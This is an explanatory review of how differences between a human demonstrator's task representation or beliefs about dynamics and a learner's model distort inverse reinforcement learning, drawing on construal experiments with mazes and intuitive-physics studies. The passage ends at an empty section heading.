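# When a demonstrator and a learning system represent the same task differently: effects on inverse reinforcement learning

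## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about how a demonstrator sees the task

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A computer system, the learner, records the behaviour of a person, the demonstrator. It then searches for the reward function, a numerical score over situations, that best explains this behaviour. Engineers use IRL when nobody can write the reward function by hand. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, safe driving and much else. An inferred reward can also be used in situations that nobody demonstrated. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that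 infers from meals at home that a person dislikes spinach, and can then predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a theory of how a demonstrator's goals lead to actions. The usual theory is that the demonstrator plans over the same states as the learner and expects the same results from each action. But people often plan over a few coarse features of a situation, and they have false beliefs about what their actions will do. A learner that ignores this can wrongly attribute a deliberate choice to an unusual preference or an error.

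### The decision problem and its inverse

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task whose consequences unfold over time. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, and γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s.

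*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses a small driving task of this kind. A car moves up a grid, with a reward of −1 for going straight and −2 for going diagonally. The reward is +100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car on it slips to the left or right with probability 0.4.

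The value of an action combines its immediate reward with what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. For an icy cell next to a parked car, the sum includes some chance of losing 100, which is the only reason to steer around the ice. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses R to find a good policy, while IRL infers R from a policy or samples of one.

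People do not always pick the best action, so most IRL methods suppose that they pick better actions more often. In the Boltzmann-rational model the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better options. Given two actions worth 1 and 0, a demonstrator with β = 0 chooses at random. With β = 1 the demonstrator picks the better action 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Versions of the model differ in the V they use. Some assume perfect choices from s′ onwards, while *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses a "soft" value, the logarithm of Σ exp Q, which assumes the same randomness in later choices.

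Suppose the learner has a recorded trajectory ζ, a list of states and of the actions the demonstrator took in them. Under a candidate reward, the likelihood of the trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

P(ζ | R) = Π_t π_R(a_t | s_t)

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward, P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R), where P(R) is how plausible that reward was beforehand. In practice, the learner solves the MDP for each candidate reward in turn, looks up how probable each recorded action would have been, and multiplies these probabilities.

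### Two inputs besides the reward

The notation P(ζ | R) suggests that the likelihood depends on the reward alone. But every factor in the product needs a Q, every Q needs a transition function, and both need a set of states to range over. Written out in full, the demonstrator's policy would be

π(a | φ_H(s); R, T_H, β)

where φ_H(s) is the situation as the demonstrator represents it and T_H, the internal dynamics, is what the demonstrator believes actions will do. Standard IRL fills both places with the learner's own material. It puts the learner's state s where φ_H(s) belongs, and the learner's T where T_H belongs.

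Using T in place of T_H is easy to miss because it is easily confused with a less questionable assumption, that the learner knows the task's dynamics. Rane and colleagues observe that IRL papers typically make this assumption. The likelihood also requires the demonstrator to plan with those same dynamics. This does not follow, since a learner can know the physics of a road exactly and still be wrong about what the driver believes. According to Reddy and colleagues, most existing IRL algorithms nevertheless treat the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics as correct, and learn incorrect rewards when they are not.

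States raise a similar problem. The formula conditions each action on s_t, the learner's description of the situation at time t. If two states differ only in something the demonstrator does not register, the demonstrator must treat them alike. The formula allows different behaviour in each, so the learner takes the lack of a difference as evidence about the reward.

The field has made these assumptions from the start. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worried mainly that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for imperfect demonstrators by treating a path as exponentially more probable the higher its reward, and fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of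 taxi driving around Pittsburgh. They noted that a planning algorithm may capture only part of the relevant state space and so be unable to describe the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed the demonstrator to have false beliefs. In one of their examples, a person takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. The person may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. Their model infers beliefs and preferences together, and they warned that treating such systematic departures from optimal behaviour as random noise risks mistaken conclusions about what people like. Reddy and colleagues extended the idea from beliefs about the state of the world to beliefs about how actions work.

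### State abstraction and the two representations

A state abstraction is a mapping φ from detailed states to fewer, coarser ones. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) call the detailed MDP the "ground" MDP and the one φ induces from it the "abstract" MDP. Two ground states merge when φ maps them to the same abstract state. A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, such as a robot arm's distance to a laptop. Keeping only some features is a state abstraction, because dropping a feature merges the states that differ only in that feature.

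If φ merges states only when each action has the same optimal value in all of them, a planner loses no value by using the coarse version. Abel and colleagues show that, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, merging states whose optimal action values lie within ε of each other reduces the value the planner achieves by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². A person with limited time and attention therefore has good reason to plan coarsely. However, this guarantee covers only the planner's own results, not what a learner infers from watching. Someone who ignores a trivial difference in value may choose the same way every time, and under a Boltzmann model with a fixed β, that consistency looks like a large difference in value.

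In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) write φ_H for the person's representation of the task and φ_R for the robot's. Each takes in a history of observations and returns what its owner uses to judge the task. Their observations differ because the robot receives joint angles and camera images, while the person sees and hears. If the task is to carry a coffee mug, φ_R might contain the efficiency of the movement, the tilt of the mug and the distance to the user's belongings. The person's reward is a function of φ_H, so their demonstrations and corrections also depend on φ_H, but the robot interprets them as if they depended on φ_R.

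Bobu and colleagues consider it unreasonable, for practical reasons, to expect the demonstrator's and the robot's representations to match in real settings. A designer who lists features by hand will leave some out. A robot that works directly from raw observations leaves nothing out in principle, but it needs a large and varied dataset to learn a reward that holds up in new places, and data from people are expensive to collect. Neural networks that compress the observations into learned features have the same problem.

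The way φ_R and φ_H differ matters as much as whether they differ. φ_R is coarser than φ_H if it merges every pair of states that φ_H merges, and some other pairs too. Haug and colleagues study a learner with the coarser representation. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩, and that the learner receives only A^L φ(s), where A^L is a matrix that, in the simplest case, keeps some of the features and deletes the others. In their example, a human driver who thinks in terms of what is happening in the traffic teaches a car that has distance sensors and cameras. The driver makes no mistake, but the car's features can't express the reward.

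The person may instead have the coarser representation. Rane and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who does not distinguish a bike lane from the rest of the street and so stands in it while waiting for the lights to change. An observer who does distinguish the lane, and assumes the pedestrian does too, could conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Often neither representation is coarser than the other, because each keeps something the other drops. For example, a driver might watch whether pedestrians have noticed the car but pay no attention to ice, while the learner has a road-friction sensor but no measure of where people are looking. Such cases are probably common in practice. Bobu and colleagues ask that a robot's representation capture everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant, and a set of features can easily omit something relevant while including something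 irrelevant. Adding sensors may not solve the problem, because they help where the learner makes too few distinctions but widen the gap where the person already makes fewer distinctions than the learner.

### Why a missing feature is also a false belief about dynamics

What the demonstrator notices (φ_H) and what he or she believes (T_H) are connected, because planning requires predictions, and a planner can make predictions only from what the representation contains.

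Take a driver who does not represent ice. Banerjee and colleagues treat a state as a collection of objects with their properties, and let C be the set of objects the driver has in mind. Cutting the state s down to those objects gives s[C], and the driver plans with the transition function

T_C(s′ | s, a) = T(s′[C] | s[C], a)

The right-hand side is the real transition function applied to the road with the ice removed. Steering always works on that road, so under T_C a car going straight over the patch stays on course with probability 1. In the real state, that probability is 0.6. The driver may never have formed an opinion about ice, but plans exactly like someone who is certain that ice is harmless.

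Leaving something out can distort the dynamics in another way, by averaging. In the scheme of Abel and colleagues, the transition probabilities of a merged state are a weighted average of those of its members, with weights ω that sum to one:

T_A(x′ | x, a) = Σ_{g in x} ω(g) Σ_{g′ in x′} T(g′ | g, a)

Suppose a driver lumps icy and dry cells together as "road", gives the icy ones a weight of one tenth, and so expects to slip with probability 0.04 everywhere. That estimate is too high for dry road and far too low for ice. A driver who has deleted ice from their model expects no slipping at all, so the two drivers may well choose different routes. Saying that someone "ignores" a feature therefore doesn't specify which of these two models T_H is.

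Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define the simplification as a change to the dynamics. A construal, the simplified version of a task that a person plans with, includes only some of the task's cause-and-effect relationships and leaves the states, actions and utility function unchanged. Someone rearranging a living room may include the effect of pulling on the coffee table but leave out the effect of bumping into the couch, and then stumble over the couch while pulling the table. Their theory of value-guided construal addresses which details people tend to leave out. Banerjee and colleagues also simplify the reward, so that R_C(s, a) = R(s[C], a). A driver who overlooks a traffic cone foresees neither the collision nor the penalty for it. The driver still dislikes hitting cones, though, and a learner should recover that dislike.

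Leaving out a feature that doesn't affect the transitions, such as the colour of a parked car, makes no prediction false. A person can also represent everything relevant and still get the dynamics wrong. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people's judgements about projectiles are closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newtonian mechanics. These people can see the projectile but underestimate its inertia. T_H is therefore the more general notion, because dropped features are only one source of error in it.

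In a recorded drive, the driver's steering depends on the dynamics they expect, T_H, but where the car ends up depends on the real dynamics, T. Estimating T_H from the observed outcomes would only recover T, so any evidence about what the driver expected has to come from their actions.

How much harm can the wrong transition function do? Rane and colleagues borrow a bound from earlier work on IRL under mismatched dynamics. It compares a policy learned with the demonstrator's construal T̃ and a policy learned with the true T, and limits the difference in their performance on the real task to

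γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max_{s,a} ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

where |R|max is the size of the largest reward and the last factor adds up the differences in probability over all next states, at the state and action where the total is greatest. The formula shows what to worry about: long horizons, high stakes and large errors about what actions do. As a guarantee it is weak. For the driver who has deleted ice the last factor is 0.8, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a gap of 72 times the largest reward. No two policies can differ by more than 20 times that amount in any case.

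### Two ways to fit the wrong model

Give a learner the wrong φ or the wrong T and it will still return an answer, because it has two quantities left to adjust. The Boltzmann model makes the odds between two actions a simple function of their values:

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Let *a* be driving straight over the ice and *b* be steering round it. The driver who does not represent ice picks *a* nearly every time, because under T_C it is the shorter way to the same goal. The learner computes Q with the real T, under which *a* risks hitting a parked car, so the bracket is negative for the driver's true reward. But the left-hand side must be positive to fit the data.

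The learner can change the reward until the bracket turns positive, either by adding a bonus for driving on ice or by inferring that the driver hardly minds collisions. Either reward fits the driver's behaviour on this stretch of road. But a reward is meant for use elsewhere, and a system that optimises one with a bonus for ice will favour icy roads.

The learner can instead keep the reward and lower β. While the bracket is negative, every positive β gives the observed choice a probability below one half, so β = 0 fits best for this decision alone, and the learner attributes the driver's behaviour to chance. But β is usually a single number for the whole trajectory. A learner that lowers it to accommodate the ice will also predict mistakes at the cones and the parked cars, which the driver handles without difficulty, and it will infer less from the choices there that do reveal what the driver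 wants. Both responses misattribute the behaviour to a preference or to noise, when the person's representation or beliefs caused it.

A learner whose own features are too coarse has less freedom to adjust the reward. Haug and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends at all on what A^L deletes, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can express. (Under the zero reward, all behaviour is equally good, and the Boltzmann model makes the same predictions as it does with β = 0.) An optimal demonstrator therefore looks fallible, and the inferred β falls. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a finite task this set has corners, and a policy at a corner can remain optimal under some reward the learner can express, so for small grids the result is better read as a tendency than as a law. A companion theorem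 bounds the demonstrator's apparent shortfall, which shrinks to zero as the true reward depends less on the deleted features.

A learner that is free to adjust reward and β together can still fail to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, as well as misread the motives. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a simulated driver with a bias towards ignoring ice, in a scenario they had chosen as hard for reward inference. They gave the learner the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. It then fitted a bonus for driving on ice between cones, a rate of purely random actions, the discount factor and β. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. The fitted policy crossed the first and largely avoided the second, and it was so much noisier than the original that it sometimes failed to reach the goal.

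## How people simplify a task before they plan

Banerjee and colleagues programmed their simulated driver to overlook ice. Real drivers also overlook things, and a learner that could predict which things would know a good deal about φ_H before it saw any behaviour. Ho and colleagues' theory of value-guided construal makes such predictions. It assumes that attention takes effort, so a detail is worth keeping in mind only if planning with it improves the result enough to outweigh the effort of representing it.

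### Choosing what to represent

According to the theory, a person in state s selects a construal C, plans as if only the objects in C existed, and carries out this plan, π_C, in the real world, where the omitted objects still get in the way. Banerjee and colleagues write the merit of a construal, its "value of representation", as

VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) + Cost(C)

V(s, π_C) is the reward the plan actually yields, which may be far less than the person expects. Cost(C) is the negative of the number of objects in C, so adding an object is worthwhile only if it increases the reward by at least one unit.

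Their example is a driver who wants to pass another car on the highway. A second car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked by the side of the road. With invented rewards, the sums might come out like this:

| Objects represented | What the driver does | V(s, π_C) | Cost(C) | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs into the car ahead | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Car being passed | Pulls out in front of the car in the passing lane | −30 | −1 | −31 |
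| Car being passed and car in the passing lane | Waits for a gap, then passes | 20 | −2 | 18 |
| All three cars | Waits for a gap, then passes | 20 | −3 | 17 |

Representing the parked car doesn't change the drive, so it only adds mental effort. The best construal contains the two moving cars.

In the theory, people do not always choose the best construal. Each construal has a probability proportional to exp(VOR(s, C)/α), and the smaller α is, the more reliably people choose the best one. With α = 1, the value Banerjee and colleagues in effect use, the driver still represents the parked car on about 27% of drives. With α = 0.1, which Ho and colleagues chose for their predictions, the driver almost never does. The probability that a person represents an object is the sum of the probabilities of all construals that include it, and experiments can test this prediction.

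The scale of the rewards matters here, unlike in the Boltzmann model of action, where doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. If representing an object always takes one unit of effort, doubling the rewards makes more objects worth representing, so a person should take in more of the scene on a dangerous road than on a quiet one.

The formula also limits how costly an omission can be. If C* is the best construal and O is the set of all objects, then VOR(s, C*) is at least VOR(s, O), and rearranging gives

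V(s, π_O) − V(s, π_C*) ≤ |O| − |C*|

The person loses at most one unit of reward for each object left out. Leaving out ice next to a parked car would lose more than that. A collision in the driving task loses the driver 100 units of reward and the chance of reaching the goal, so even a 1% risk of collision outweighs the effort of representing the ice. A driver who chose construals by value alone would therefore notice the ice. Banerjee and colleagues had to extend the theory to model a driver who doesn't.

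### Testing the theory in mazes

Ho and colleagues tested value-guided construal with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal. Every maze had a cross of walls in the centre, surrounded by seven blue obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. In most of the experiments, participants could see the whole maze while they planned, so they had all the information they needed and only had to decide which obstacles to take into account.

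In the model of this task, each obstacle contributes one cause-effect relationship, which is that it blocks the dot. The transition function the person plans with multiplies together the relationships in the construal:

T_C(s′ | s, a) ∝ Π_{i in C} f_i(s′ | s, a)

The relationship for pressing a key gives a probability of almost 1 to moving one square and a tiny probability to staying put. The relationship for an obstacle gives a probability of 0 to moving into it. If C includes both, only staying put has a nonzero probability after multiplication, and rescaling raises that probability to 1. If C leaves out the obstacle, the person expects to pass through it. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the dot reaches the goal, so a plan that pushes forever against an obstacle left out of C has a total discounted reward of −100 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used.

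The researchers could not observe construals directly, so they measured traces of them. After some mazes, they highlighted each obstacle and asked participants how aware of it they had been, on an eight-point scale rescaled to 0 to 1. After other mazes, they showed participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. In two further experiments, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, so mouse movements showed which obstacles people checked while planning. The table shows how much each measure rose when the model's probability for an obstacle rose by one standard deviation.

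| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles visible throughout | 161 | Awareness | +0.133 |
| Obstacles vanish at the first move | 162 | Awareness | +0.115 |
| Specially designed "critical" mazes | 78 | Awareness | +0.175 |
| Critical mazes | 78 | Correct recall | Odds × 1.9 |
| Critical mazes | 78 | Confidence in recall | +0.104 |
| Obstacles hidden, original mazes | 167 | Looking up the obstacle | Odds × 2.0 |
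| Obstacles hidden, critical mazes | 179 | Looking up the obstacle | Odds × 2.2 |

Recall accuracy and confidence come from the same 78 people. All the experiments were online, and Ho and colleagues registered their predictions in advance.

A person might remember an obstacle because it stood out or because the dot passed close to it. To test for these effects, Ho and colleagues recruited control groups who did no planning. One group saw the same patterns for as long as the original participants had studied them, but only had to watch for a red dot. Another followed a marked trail along the original participants' routes. Both then answered the same questions. When the analysis took the controls' answers into account, the model's effect on awareness in the critical mazes fell from 0.175 to 0.054, so much of that effect overlaps with what looking and moving would produce without planning. The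 effect on recall accuracy barely changed (its log-odds coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.58), so recall is better evidence that planning itself shaped what people represented.

Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten rival predictors. Six were simple facts about position and movement, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal or from the route taken. Two came from "successor representations", which encode a place by the places a traveller is likely to reach from it. Two came from heuristic search, in which the planner has the full maze in mind and imagines promising sequences of moves. Such a planner would encounter some obstacles more often than others in these imagined moves, and would become more aware of them as a by-product of planning.

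To compare the predictors, they fitted them all together and then removed them one at a time. In the first experiment, distance from the route taken mattered most. Removing it worsened the fit by 1,080 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, while removing value-guided construal worsened it by 499. Distance also mattered most in the experiment with vanishing obstacles. These results are hard to interpret because the obstacles that affect a plan usually lie beside the route. The critical mazes separate the two explanations, since they contain obstacles that affect the choice of route but lie far from the route taken. In these mazes, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit for recall accuracy by 112 points, while removing distance worsened it by only 6. The heuristic-search predictors made almost no difference to any measure of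 memory.

### Construals that grow during planning

The basic theory has people settle on one construal before they plan. Ho and colleagues also worked out a version in which a person can revise the construal at every step. If U(s) is the reward in state s and |C′ − C| is the number of objects that C′ adds to C, the value of being in state s with construal C is

V(s, C) = U(s) + max_C′ [ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, C′) V(s′, C′) − |C′ − C| ]

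P(s′ | s, C′) is the probability of reaching s′ from s by following the plan that C′ yields. This version of the model penalizes only additions, so a person can add an obstacle when it becomes relevant instead of keeping it in mind from the start. The comparison with the ten rivals used this version, which also predicts how long a person keeps each obstacle in mind.

Both versions depend on V(s, π_C), the value of a plan in the real task. This is a difficulty because computing the value exactly requires simulating the whole task, including the objects the person is supposed to be leaving out. Ho and colleagues computed the basic version by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, or 128 plans for a maze with seven obstacles. They present the theory as a standard for what an ideal planner with limited attention would represent, and leave open how people arrive at that representation.

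Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a model that avoids the exhaustive search. A person begins with only the dot, the goal and the central walls in mind. The person plans a route as if the rest of the maze were empty and follows it in imagination, checking each next step against the picture. If the step would enter an obstacle, the person adds that obstacle to the construal and plans again from there. The person may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while. The person never compares construals, so the final one consists of what they ran into in imagination and still remember. This is close to the by-product explanation, except that the planner starts from a nearly empty maze.

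Chen and colleagues reanalysed data from Ho and colleagues to compare two models, just-in-time planning and value-guided construal. The models predicted recall in the critical mazes almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 respectively, and their predictions were nearly the same. Just-in-time planning did better in the experiments with hidden obstacles, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. But participants in those experiments had to uncover obstacles one by one and could hardly have considered the whole maze in advance, so this difference is weaker evidence about how people plan when everything is in view.

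A physics task gives a cleaner comparison of value-guided construal and just-in-time simulation. Participants saw a ball above an array of fixed obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would land in, and then had to remember where an obstacle had been. Chen and colleagues designed some scenes with obstacles that the ball was sure to hit but that didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Other obstacles had a large effect, but the ball hit them in only half of the noisy simulations. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the obstacles that affect the outcome, and just-in-time simulation predicts better memory for those the ball hits more often. People had better memory for the obstacles the ball was sure to hit. Their recall correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and at −0.65 with value-guided construal, neither of which had been fitted to these scenes.

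Predicting where a ball will fall differs from choosing a route, and in both tasks the scene stayed still and in full view during planning. Chen and colleagues also suggest that people in a familiar place may start from a construal they have learned is useful. The result still weakens the claim that people represent what is valuable. They may instead represent what they happen to encounter, which is much the same in most mazes.

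The difference matters most when two routes look equally good at first and an obstacle further along blocks one of them. Under value-guided construal, a person always represents that obstacle, but under the just-in-time model, they do so only if the first route they imagine leads that way. Two people with the same goal may then both take the open route, one after seeing that the other route was blocked and one without considering that route. And if no obstacle blocks the first route a person imagines, nothing prompts them to look for features that would have made another route better, so the limit of one unit of reward per omitted object no longer applies.

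### Attention spreads to neighbouring objects

The layout of a scene also affects what people represent. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the experiments by Ho and colleagues and ran a new laboratory experiment in which 35 people planned routes through 24 new mazes. They predicted each person's awareness of an obstacle from that person's awareness of the other obstacles in the maze, ranked by distance from it. In the first dataset, awareness of the two nearest obstacles had coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29, while awareness of the two furthest had coefficients of −0.13 each. People who noticed an obstacle also tended to notice whatever was next to it, relevant or not. This pattern held in all three datasets and remained after they controlled for the predictions of value-guided construal, in which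 an obstacle's neighbours matter only if they affect the plan.

They proposed a correction based on the idea of attention as a spotlight. The new probability for an obstacle is the average of its original probability and the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares:

P_new(i) = ½ [P(i) + mean of P over the neighbours of i]

An irrelevant obstacle's probability rises from 0 to 0.4 if its neighbours average 0.8, and a relevant obstacle's probability falls from 1 to 0.5 if its neighbours are all irrelevant. The corrected model predicted awareness better in all three datasets. In the laboratory data, the whole improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. The original model already did well when the relevant obstacles were on one side.

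A person can therefore miss something important because of where it is. If the same is true on the road, a driver might overlook a child standing among parked cars but notice the same child on an empty pavement, although the child matters equally in both cases. Tracking the driver's eyes would not necessarily reveal the difference. The laboratory participants were told to keep looking at the centre of the maze, and eye tracking confirmed that they mostly did, but they were still more aware of some obstacles than others.

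People also differed in stable ways. Some concentrated on one half of the maze even when relevant obstacles lay on both sides, and those who did so in one set of mazes tended to do so in another (rank correlation 0.88). Fitting the width of the spotlight to each person greatly improved the predictions, but da Silva Castanheira and colleagues advise caution because they had few trials per person and could not fit a width for seven of the 35.

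These departures from the ideal construal seem to have done little harm. Participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds while staying close to the shortest route, and they were faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model. In tasks this easy, people with quite different construals can act almost identically.

### Construals carried over from earlier tasks

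A construal can also persist after it has stopped being useful. In Karl Duncker's candle problem from the 1940s, people get a candle, matches and a box of tacks and must mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people fail because they think of the box only as a container for the tacks. They know that one can tack a box to a wall, and they accept the answer as soon as they see it.

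Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, attribute such failures to the mental effort of representing details, as in value-guided construal, and the mental effort of switching from one kind of simplification to another. They tested this in two online experiments, with 377 and 294 participants, using mazes made of notched blocks. Participants could represent the blocks as solid or include the notches. Mark Ho writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the notches were of little use in the early mazes but offered shortcuts in later ones. People learned to ignore the notches and kept ignoring them even when a notch would have given a better route. A model that included both kinds of effort accounted for participants' good routes, poor routes and reaction times.

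Suppose a learner sees only the later mazes and records someone walking all the way round a block that has a usable gap. It could easily conclude that the person dislikes narrow gaps. Nothing in those mazes would correct the mistake, because the explanation lies in the earlier ones.

Banerjee and colleagues allow for longer experience by adding a bias term H_λ to the choice of construal:

P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H_λ(s, C))

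The weights λ raise or lower the chance that a person attends to a given kind of object, regardless of its value in the current task. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice, and someone from southern California a negative one. With a weight of −10, a simulated driver overlooked one patch of ice but noticed another and steered around it. With a weight of −100, it drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars. A driver with a fixed bias against noticing ice may therefore still notice some patches when the stakes are high enough.

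### Consequences for a learner

Under value-guided construal, a person's representation φ_H depends on both the task and the reward, which the learner is trying to infer. A driver with eggs on the back seat has much more reason to represent potholes than a driver with an empty car. The learner therefore cannot find φ_H once and reuse it as a fixed list of features. It would need to work out what a person would represent under each reward it considers.

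The reason for an omission therefore affects what a learner can infer from it. If the driver chose the construal by value, failing to notice potholes is evidence about preferences, because a driver who minded them enough would have kept them in mind. If the driver overlooked the potholes because they lay among irrelevant objects, or because there were none on yesterday's road, the same behaviour is little or no evidence about preferences. The experiments suggest that a learner should expect a mixture of these causes. They also give it some help in distinguishing them, because it can often observe the layout of the scene and sometimes the earlier tasks.

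Predicting construals also takes computation. Each additional object doubles the number of possible construals, so a road with 20 objects has over a million. The just-in-time model needs less computation because the learner can simulate a person planning a few times and count how often each object appears. People also simplify their policies. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, participants used simpler policies as the environment became less predictable, and the fitted β also fell, so a β estimated in one environment may be wrong for another.

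One person's construal of the same task may vary from one demonstration to the next. Banerjee and colleagues have their simulated driver draw a construal at the start of each drive and keep it to the end. A driver whose construal leaves out ice today will drive straight over every patch, but may avoid them all tomorrow if the new construal includes ice. The Boltzmann model does not capture this pattern because it treats each decision as a separate draw. A learner that pools the two drives will find that the driver crossed ice about half the time and may infer indifference to it, even though the driver acted consistently with the construal on each drive.

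## How beliefs about dynamics change the feedback people give

People can mispredict the motion of objects they are looking at, as well as hazards they left out of their plans, such as ice on a road. In 1981, Caramazza, McCloskey and Green showed participants diagrams of a swinging pendulum and asked them to draw the ball's path if someone cut the cord. At the top of its swing the ball is momentarily still, so it would drop straight down, but about a third of the participants thought it would follow a curve. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported similar results from college students in 1980. A ball that leaves a curved tube rolls on in a straight line, but 33% of the students drew it still curving after a C-shaped tube, and 51% did so after a spiral one. These students all erred in the same direction, whereas random errors would have bent some paths the other way.

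### Beliefs that change with the task

People who draw the wrong path do not always act on it. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave 32 students three versions of the pendulum problem. The students moved a bucket to catch a ball after its cord was cut, chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would fall into a fixed bucket, and drew the ball's path on paper. The on-screen tasks hid the ball's fall, so the students had to predict it. Newtonian physics with some added uncertainty best explained how 24 of the 32 caught and released the ball, but only seven drew roughly correct paths. A mistaken theory of motion better explained how the other eight caught and released it, yet none of them drew the paths it predicts. In a second experiment, some students watched the pendulum swing before they drew, but Smith and colleagues found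 no sign that this led them to use more accurate physics.

Similarly, according to *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, the belief that heavy objects fall faster affects people's predictions about falling objects but not how they time their hands to catch one. The same person's internal dynamics T_H may therefore differ between tasks. For example, someone may anticipate a robot arm's motion well when guiding it by hand but misjudge a diagram of its planned path. If a learner estimates T_H from one kind of behaviour, the estimate may be wrong for another.

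More realistic material does not always help. Croom and Firestone (2024), in *Tangled Physics*, showed people photographs of two knots and asked which would better withstand a pull. Some knots were many times stronger than others, but people's choices did not follow the real order of strength. Videos and diagrams of the knots' structure did not fix this. In a further experiment, people could tell the structures apart but still misjudged the knots' strength. In this report's terms, φ_H contained the relevant details, but T_H was wrong about what pulling would do.

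### A randomized trial with grid worlds

These experiments measured predictions, not the feedback from which a system would learn a reward. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tested whether changing people's beliefs about dynamics also changes their feedback. Its online experiment had 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, who helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie.

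Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with between 12 and 25 holes. The researchers solved every map twice with the same rewards of −1 for each step, +10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. In the stable version, Elfie always moves as planned. In the slippery version, she slips towards the hole with probability 1/3 on any tile next to one. The expected penalty for stepping on such a tile is therefore about 33, while each extra step of a detour loses only 1 point. As a result, the best route can pass right beside holes in the stable version but avoids those tiles in the slippery version, even though Elfie's goal is the same.

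All participants saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to play on one of them. As baseline measures of belief and behaviour, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two plans, one beside the cliff edges and one away from them, and drew some routes of their own. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read one of two messages. The "safe" message said that the ground was stable and the cliff edges were completely safe. The "danger" message said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither message told participants which route to choose. Afterwards, participants again rated the plan beside the edges on a scale from 1 to 5.

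They then gave feedback in three games, in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

- In the comparison game, they chose between a route suited to stable ground and a route suited to slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles to stop Elfie's plan, and she replanned from the point where they had stopped her.

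Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not revise their beliefs by watching her slip or stay upright.

For each game, the researchers compared a participant's routes with routes sampled from the two solutions. They used dynamic time warping, a distance between paths that allows for differences in length and pace, and computed

Y = (d_stable + 125 − d_slippery) / 2

Here d_stable and d_slippery are the average distances from the stable and slippery solutions, and 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that follows the edge of the map. A high score means the participant favoured cautious routes. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

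### How much of the effect passes through belief

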